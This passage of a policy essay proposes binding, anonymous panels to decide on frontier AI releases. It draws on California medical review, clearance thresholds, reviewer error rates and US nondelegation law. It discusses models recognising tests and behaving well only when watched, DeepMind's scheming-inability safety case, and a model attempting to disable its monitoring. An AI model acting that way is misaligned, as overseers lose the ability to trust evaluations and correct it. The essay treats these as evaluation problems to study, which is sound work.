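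A panel member looking for a job could also break secrecy by privately telling the developer how they had voted. Panel members would need a legal duty to keep their role secret, and probably a waiting period before they could work for a company they had judged. The developer would also have to let the oversight body vet the people who read its secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give up that power voluntarily.

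The split design would help most where the evidence is ambiguous. When METR judged whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, it needed Anthropic's cooperation for its other work. Three unnamed people who needed nothing from Anthropic could have judged the same evidence with less to lose. The design would add little to a simple test of whether a model can break into a computer, because the result needs less interpretation.

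It would also lose some of what the testers know. People who have spent months inside a company notice things that are hard to record in writing, such as which employees seemed reluctant to answer. The panel could question the testers, but only in writing and with the developer reading the answers.

Even if someone else wrote the conclusion, the developer would still know who had gathered the evidence. It could blame the testers for an adverse decision, even if they had not recommended one, and give them less access next time. The testers would also choose which leads to follow and what to emphasise. The worry about future invitations that METR disclosed in its Hugging Face report would therefore remain.

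The oversight body could reduce this pressure by assigning the testers, guaranteeing their access and letting the panel order further tests. The panel should be able to read the original logs as well as the testers' summary. It could then correct a summary that made a worrying log sound harmless, but it might never learn about a log the testers chose not to request.

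## Binding decisions and limited appeals when the question is safety

A panel of unnamed reviewers could conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, and the developer could release it anyway. California avoids this problem in medicine by making the reviewer's decision binding and limiting appeals. Whether AI evaluation can do the same depends on how closely a safety judgement resembles a judgement of medical necessity.

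### Six differences from a medical decision

| | Medical necessity | Safety of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | State treatment guidelines and a legal definition | No agreed measure for many dangers |
| People affected | One patient, who takes part in the review | Many outsiders, who take no part |
| What the reviewer examines | A fixed file | A model that the developer keeps changing |
| Frequency | 152,351 determination letters in 2025 | Perhaps 30 major releases a year |
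| Cost of a mistake | A patient goes without treatment, or an insurer pays for an unnecessary one | A useful model arrives late, or a dangerous one harms many people |
| Later feedback | Some, from how the patient fares | Very little, unless something goes badly wrong |

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, had no settled standards for their review. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm, but it did not define severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Medical reviewers in California don't have to choose their own standard, because the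 Labor Code defines necessary treatment.

If only the developer and the evaluator can take part in a review, a binding decision settles the matter for people whom nobody represented. A patient whose hospital goes offline in an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, had no part in the review that cleared the model and probably never heard of it. An injured worker, by contrast, can send in evidence, decline a treatment she considers too risky, and appeal if she loses.

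Developers also keep adding the abilities that worry safety reviewers. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, makes a product more useful. DeepMind cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak situational awareness as evidence of safety, so ordinary product improvements could undermine that safety case.

The small number of decisions makes it hard to learn from experience. If five developers each released a model every two months, the average pace that Kalkar and colleagues report, a panel would make 30 decisions a year. If it cleared all 30 models, and each independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that year, the chance of a year without a disaster would be about 74%. If a less careful panel cleared 30 models that each had a 3% chance, it would still be about 40%. The public would find it hard to tell the two panels apart. And if a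 panel held a model back, nobody would learn whether the model would have caused harm.

### The clearance rule

How sure a panel should be before it clears a model depends partly on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Let *p* be the probability that the model would cause a particular serious harm if the developer released it. Let *L* be the loss from wrongly releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the loss from wrongly delaying a safe one.

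- Clearing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *L*.
- Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*, because the delay is a mistake only if the model was safe.

The panel should clear the model if *pL* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*D*, that is, when *p* is below *D*/(*D* + *L*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss from a wrongful release (*L*) is 99 times the loss from a wrongful delay (*D*), the threshold falls to 1%. In many medical disputes the two losses are probably closer to equal, since failing to treat a patient and treating one unnecessarily can do similar harm.

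People will disagree about how large the two losses are. If a harm would cost $1 billion and a month's delay would cost $10 million, the threshold is about 1%. If the delay would cost $100 million, the threshold rises to about 9%. A developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate the cost of delay, for instance by counting all its lost sales, even though customers may buy a rival's model instead. Someone also has to decide how to count deaths. These are value judgements, so legislators should set the threshold and leave the panel to estimate the probability. This fits one of Kalkar and colleagues' principles, that those who set the rules should not apply them.

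A short pause needs less evidence of danger than a long one. Suppose wrongly releasing a model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly delaying it for a year, and a two-week delay would do a twenty-sixth as much harm as a year's. A year's pause is then justified if the probability of danger is above 1%, and a two-week pause if it is above about 0.04%. The lower threshold only makes sense if two weeks are enough to find out whether the danger is real and fix it.

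### Whether tests can show that a risk is so low

Suppose evaluators want to show that a model does something dangerous in fewer than 1% of cases. If they run 299 tests and find nothing, they can be 95% confident, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 299 only 5% of the time. But customers may use a model millions of times. A model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses would almost always pass the 299 tests, and would do it about ten times in a million uses.

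This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test. A hundred tests would almost certainly catch it. If it recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those, the chance of catching it would fall to about 63%. If it recognised every test, more of the same tests would not help.

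Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap between tests and real use. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked them. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model did badly on tasks of that kind, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They thought that behavioural tests alone could not justify a release where the stakes were very high.

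They also doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required concealment, so even a perfect test of stealth might miss the way a model causes harm.

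The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had unpublished evidence. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it only as research. But their work shows how hard it is to estimate *p*. They considered scoring the strength of the evidence numerically but used verbal grades instead, because the probabilities they would have needed were too subjective. A panel would probably have to state a range for *p*, and could clear a model only if the top of the range was below the threshold.

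### How many reviewers should agree

California normally uses a single medical reviewer, but a panel can catch an individual's mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a real danger 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority then misses the danger 10.4% of the time, which is the chance that exactly two miss it (3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 9.6%) plus the chance that all three do (0.2³, or 0.8%).

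| Who decides | Clears a dangerous model | Blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Majority of three, identical mistakes | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block, independent mistakes | 0.8% | 27.1% |

If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one person. Real reviewers' mistakes would partly overlap, since they would read the same record and might share assumptions. Members of Barrett's team read the safety case separately and listed their concerns before discussing them, which makes one confident colleague less likely to sway everyone. A panel could do the same and include people from different fields.

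If any one member could block a release, the panel would miss almost no dangerous models, but it would delay more than a quarter of safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 models the panel reviews are dangerous. The panel would vote two to one to clear 48 of the dangerous models and about 2,300 of the safe ones, so about 2% of the models with that vote would be dangerous. That is above the 1% threshold, so the panel should hold such models back despite the majority vote. With these error rates, the majority should prevail only if fewer than about 2.5% of all models are dangerous.

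Four reviewers could also split evenly. Under the same assumptions, about 14% of models with a tied vote would be dangerous, so a tie should count against release. In California, a tie goes to the patient, who usually has the most to lose from a wrong refusal. The AI rule would favour refusal, but it would follow the same principle, because the public has the most to lose from a wrong safety clearance.

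A member opposed to all frontier AI could abuse the power to block. Any member who objects should therefore have to identify either the evidence behind the objection or the missing evidence that would answer it. The objection could then trigger a short pause and further tests, after which a larger panel would decide.

### What should bind the developer

Decisions about access are the easiest to make binding, as Kalkar and colleagues propose with their arbitration authority. An arbitrator can decide whether an evaluator needs certain logs without knowing how to measure the danger. If the arbitrator wrongly grants access, a few people under a duty of confidentiality see secrets they did not need, whereas wrongly denying it may let a danger go unnoticed.

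Disputes over publication, such as whether Anthropic has redacted too much of a METR report, also suit a binding ruling. An outsider with authority to read the disputed passage could decide within days whether it belongs to an agreed category of confidential information. The passage should stay out of the report until the ruling, because publication can't be undone.

The developer could also be required to respond by a fixed date, as in the FRONTIER Act. The developer would still decide what to do, so a mistake by the evaluator would do little harm. A report to the company's board would prevent the managers responsible for the launch from handling the matter alone.

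A panel could go further and order a binding pause if it found a serious danger, or if the developer had refused to hand over evidence that an arbitrator had ordered it to provide. The pause should expire after a few weeks unless a public authority extends it, which would limit the harm from a mistaken order.

Under the strictest rule, a developer could not release a model until the panel had cleared it, just as American drug companies need approval before they can sell a new drug. Compulsory clearance would require the developer to show that the risk is below the threshold, whereas a power to pause requires the evaluator to find evidence of danger. Current tests can rarely show that the risk is low enough for the worst harms. Clearance would also be valuable enough to increase the pressure on evaluators, as would the legal protections that California dropped from SB 813.

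Compulsory clearance would also take time. The six members of Barrett's team each worked about one day a week for three months, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Working full time, the six could have finished in about three weeks, but their work covered only one round of comments on one danger.

A favourable decision should bind less than an adverse one. It could let the developer release the model without stopping a regulator or court from acting later. Otherwise a developer could use an old clearance as a defence against new evidence.

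### How much power a private panel can have in America

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes the main legal obstacle to a binding private panel at the federal level. The doctrine bars the federal government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private person or organisation, but private bodies may help a federal agency if they remain subordinate to it.

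The doctrine comes from two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which agreements between large coal producers and miners could set wages and hours for smaller producers, objecting that it gave some businesses power over their competitors. In 1940 the Court upheld a system in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. An AI panel that included employees of rival developers would risk the same objection as the 1936 law.

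In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to a fund that subsidises communications services. A private nonprofit manages the fund and projects its expenses, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these projections to calculate what telecommunications companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures. After publishing the rate, the FCC has 14 days to change it before it counts as approved. Opponents said the agency merely rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court replied that it was enough that nothing could take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given".

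Under this reasoning, Congress probably could not copy California's medical system exactly, because the state official has no power to change a reviewer's determination. In the FCC case, the court upheld the arrangement because the agency had the power to disagree. The doctrine limits how the federal government gives away its power, so it does not directly govern California's law.

A federal AI law could come fairly close to the California model. The panel would send its determination to an agency, which would have 14 days to adopt, change or reject it, and would have to publish its reasons for any change or rejection. If the agency did nothing, the determination would take effect as the agency's own. This would resemble the FCC's deadline, but the Court also relied on the FCC's control over the company's board and budget, so the deadline might not be enough by itself. Developers could also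 lobby the official who can overrule the panel, much as Boeing appealed to the superiors of technical experts at the Federal Aviation Administration.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body's orders may take effect before an agency reviews them. Congress let a private authority enforce safety and anti-doping rules in horse racing, with later review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit held that later review was not enough, partly because people facing penalties might settle before they got it. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the law as a whole, noting that the authority's sanctions were open to review and that the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get FTC permission in advance. Petitions for Supreme Court review of both rulings were pending on 8 September 2026. Until the Court settles the question, a government official should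 sign any order to pause a release, even if the official has only a day to consider it.

The Constitution also limits who can hold such power. The Appointments Clause governs how the federal government must appoint its officers, who hold continuing positions and exercise significant legal authority. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian group that filed a brief in the horse racing case, argues that directors of a private body with binding powers are officers too. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this claim because the racing authority is private.

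If the Supreme Court accepted Cato's argument, the president, a court or the head of a department might have to appoint an AI panel's members. If an oversight body chose experts for a single case, they might not hold a continuing position, but that would be harder to argue for experts on a standing list. Keeping the members' names secret would also fit badly with a rule meant to make officials accountable.

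The private nondelegation doctrine may not last. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned in a separate opinion in the FCC case whether the doctrine was viable at all. The majority still applied it, so legislators would be unwise to count on it disappearing.

A developer could avoid these questions by signing a contract that lets a private panel pause its releases. The panel's power would then come from the developer's consent rather than from the government. But the developer could refuse to renew the contract after an unwelcome decision.

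### Who may appeal, and on what grounds

Four of California's five grounds of appeal would work for AI with little change. A developer should be able to challenge a determination if the panel exceeded its powers, someone obtained the decision by fraud, a panel member had a serious conflict of interest, or the panel made a plain factual mistake, such as relying on test results from a different version of the model. Fraud should include hiding relevant evidence, because developers supply so much of it.

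California's discrimination ground for appeal needs rewriting for AI, since it concerns traits such as race and age, which a company does not have. It could instead cover a panel member who decided against the developer before seeing the evidence. Developers should also be able to appeal if the panel used the wrong legal test, such as a threshold of 0.1% when the law sets 1%.

Developers should not be able to appeal merely because they think the panel overestimated the danger. Some would present this disagreement as a factual mistake by the panel, so a judge should apply the same test as in California and ask whether the mistake is plain from the record, without weighing the technical evidence.

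If panel members were anonymous, the oversight body would have to check their ties on request and give a judge a sworn answer, with the names in a sealed file. This would require more disclosure than the Zuniga ruling, which kept the names even from the judge.

An AI developer would have no reason to appeal a clearance, so someone else would have to appeal on the public's behalf. Letting every citizen appeal could cause long delays, and most citizens could not see the confidential record. A public advocate with access to that record would be more practical. State attorneys general could also have the right to appeal, so that an appeal would not depend on one official's willingness to bring it. The testers could alert these officials to a mistake without becoming parties to the case.

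California's standard of clear and convincing evidence is a reasonable burden for a developer that wants to reverse a pause, because a wrong reversal could do great harm. The public advocate appealing a clearance should perhaps only have to show that the clearance was more likely than not a mistake, because wrongly rejecting the appeal could leave a dangerous model in use, which is worse than the delay caused by wrongly granting it.

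The law should also keep a pause in force during an appeal, or a developer could appeal simply to gain time for a launch. In return, the judge should have to rule quickly, perhaps within 14 days. After a clearance, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers while the public advocate has a week to appeal. It should not publish the weights during that week, because it could never recall every copy.

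If an appeal succeeds, the case should go to a new panel, as medical cases in California go to a new reviewer. The judge would correct the mistake without deciding whether the model is safe. The new panel should normally receive the same record with the mistake corrected, plus any evidence that has appeared since.

### When to reopen a case

As in medical review, a developer should be able to apply again if it has new evidence or a correction, but not merely because it wants a new panel. In the earlier example, a majority of three independent reviewers would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10.4% of the time. If the developer could take the same evidence to five separate panels, the chance that at least one would clear the model would be about 42%. When a developer does reapply, the new panel should see the earlier decision.

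Kalkar and colleagues recommend that findings cover only one version and use of a model. If a clearance were limited in the same way, a major change to the model, its tools, its safeguards or its users would require another review. Barrett and colleagues criticised DeepMind for not explaining which observed behaviour would invalidate its safety case. A panel could list such behaviour in its decision, for example an attempt by the model to disable its monitoring, and the developer would have to report it promptly.

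A clearance can become unreliable even if the model stays the same. Kalkar and colleagues point out that researchers may discover behaviour that earlier tests missed, so evaluators need a way to revise or retire methods. If a new method showed that models could recognise a widely used test, the oversight body should reopen every clearance that relied heavily on that test. It could start with the models whose failure would do the most damage.

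### The objection that the science is too young

Many supporters of outside evaluation may still think that evaluators know too little to make binding decisions. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. Kalkar and colleagues add that there are no standards yet for determining which methods are valid and which evaluators are competent.

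These weaknesses do more harm when an evaluator's decision is binding. A mistake in an advisory report may mislead readers, but a mistaken order could keep a useful model off the market, and a mistaken clearance could make customers and officials less careful. Developers might also concentrate on passing the official tests and neglect dangers the tests do not cover.

Barrett and colleagues say the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. If they are right, a panel that demanded the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power might have to reject nearly every frontier model. Politicians would then probably weaken the standard or take away the panel's power.

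Supporters can reply that someone has to decide whether to release a model, however weak the tests are. At present the developer decides, using much the same tests and with a financial interest in a favourable answer. Weak tests give as much reason to doubt the developer's confidence as to doubt the evaluator's warning. Conrad Stosz, who works at Transluce and chairs the evaluators' association, told NPR that evaluations are still among the industry's best evidence about safety. He has a professional interest in saying so, but nobody has offered a clearly better source of evidence.

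Evaluators can also answer some questions better than others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those that no existing method can measure reliably. A law could start with binding rulings on access and a duty to respond. It could allow short pauses when evaluators have directly shown a dangerous ability, for instance if a model has broken into a well-defended test network. A panel's view on whether a model has hidden goals could remain advisory for longer.

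Evaluators would need to show that a method works before its results could have more force. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, mixed into routine work where possible so that evaluators do not know which cases are tests. A validation body could do this for AI by training some models with a known hidden fault and others without one. It could then count the faults that evaluators missed and the sound models they rejected, which would replace the invented error rates in the panel example with measured ones. The results might still be too optimistic, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.
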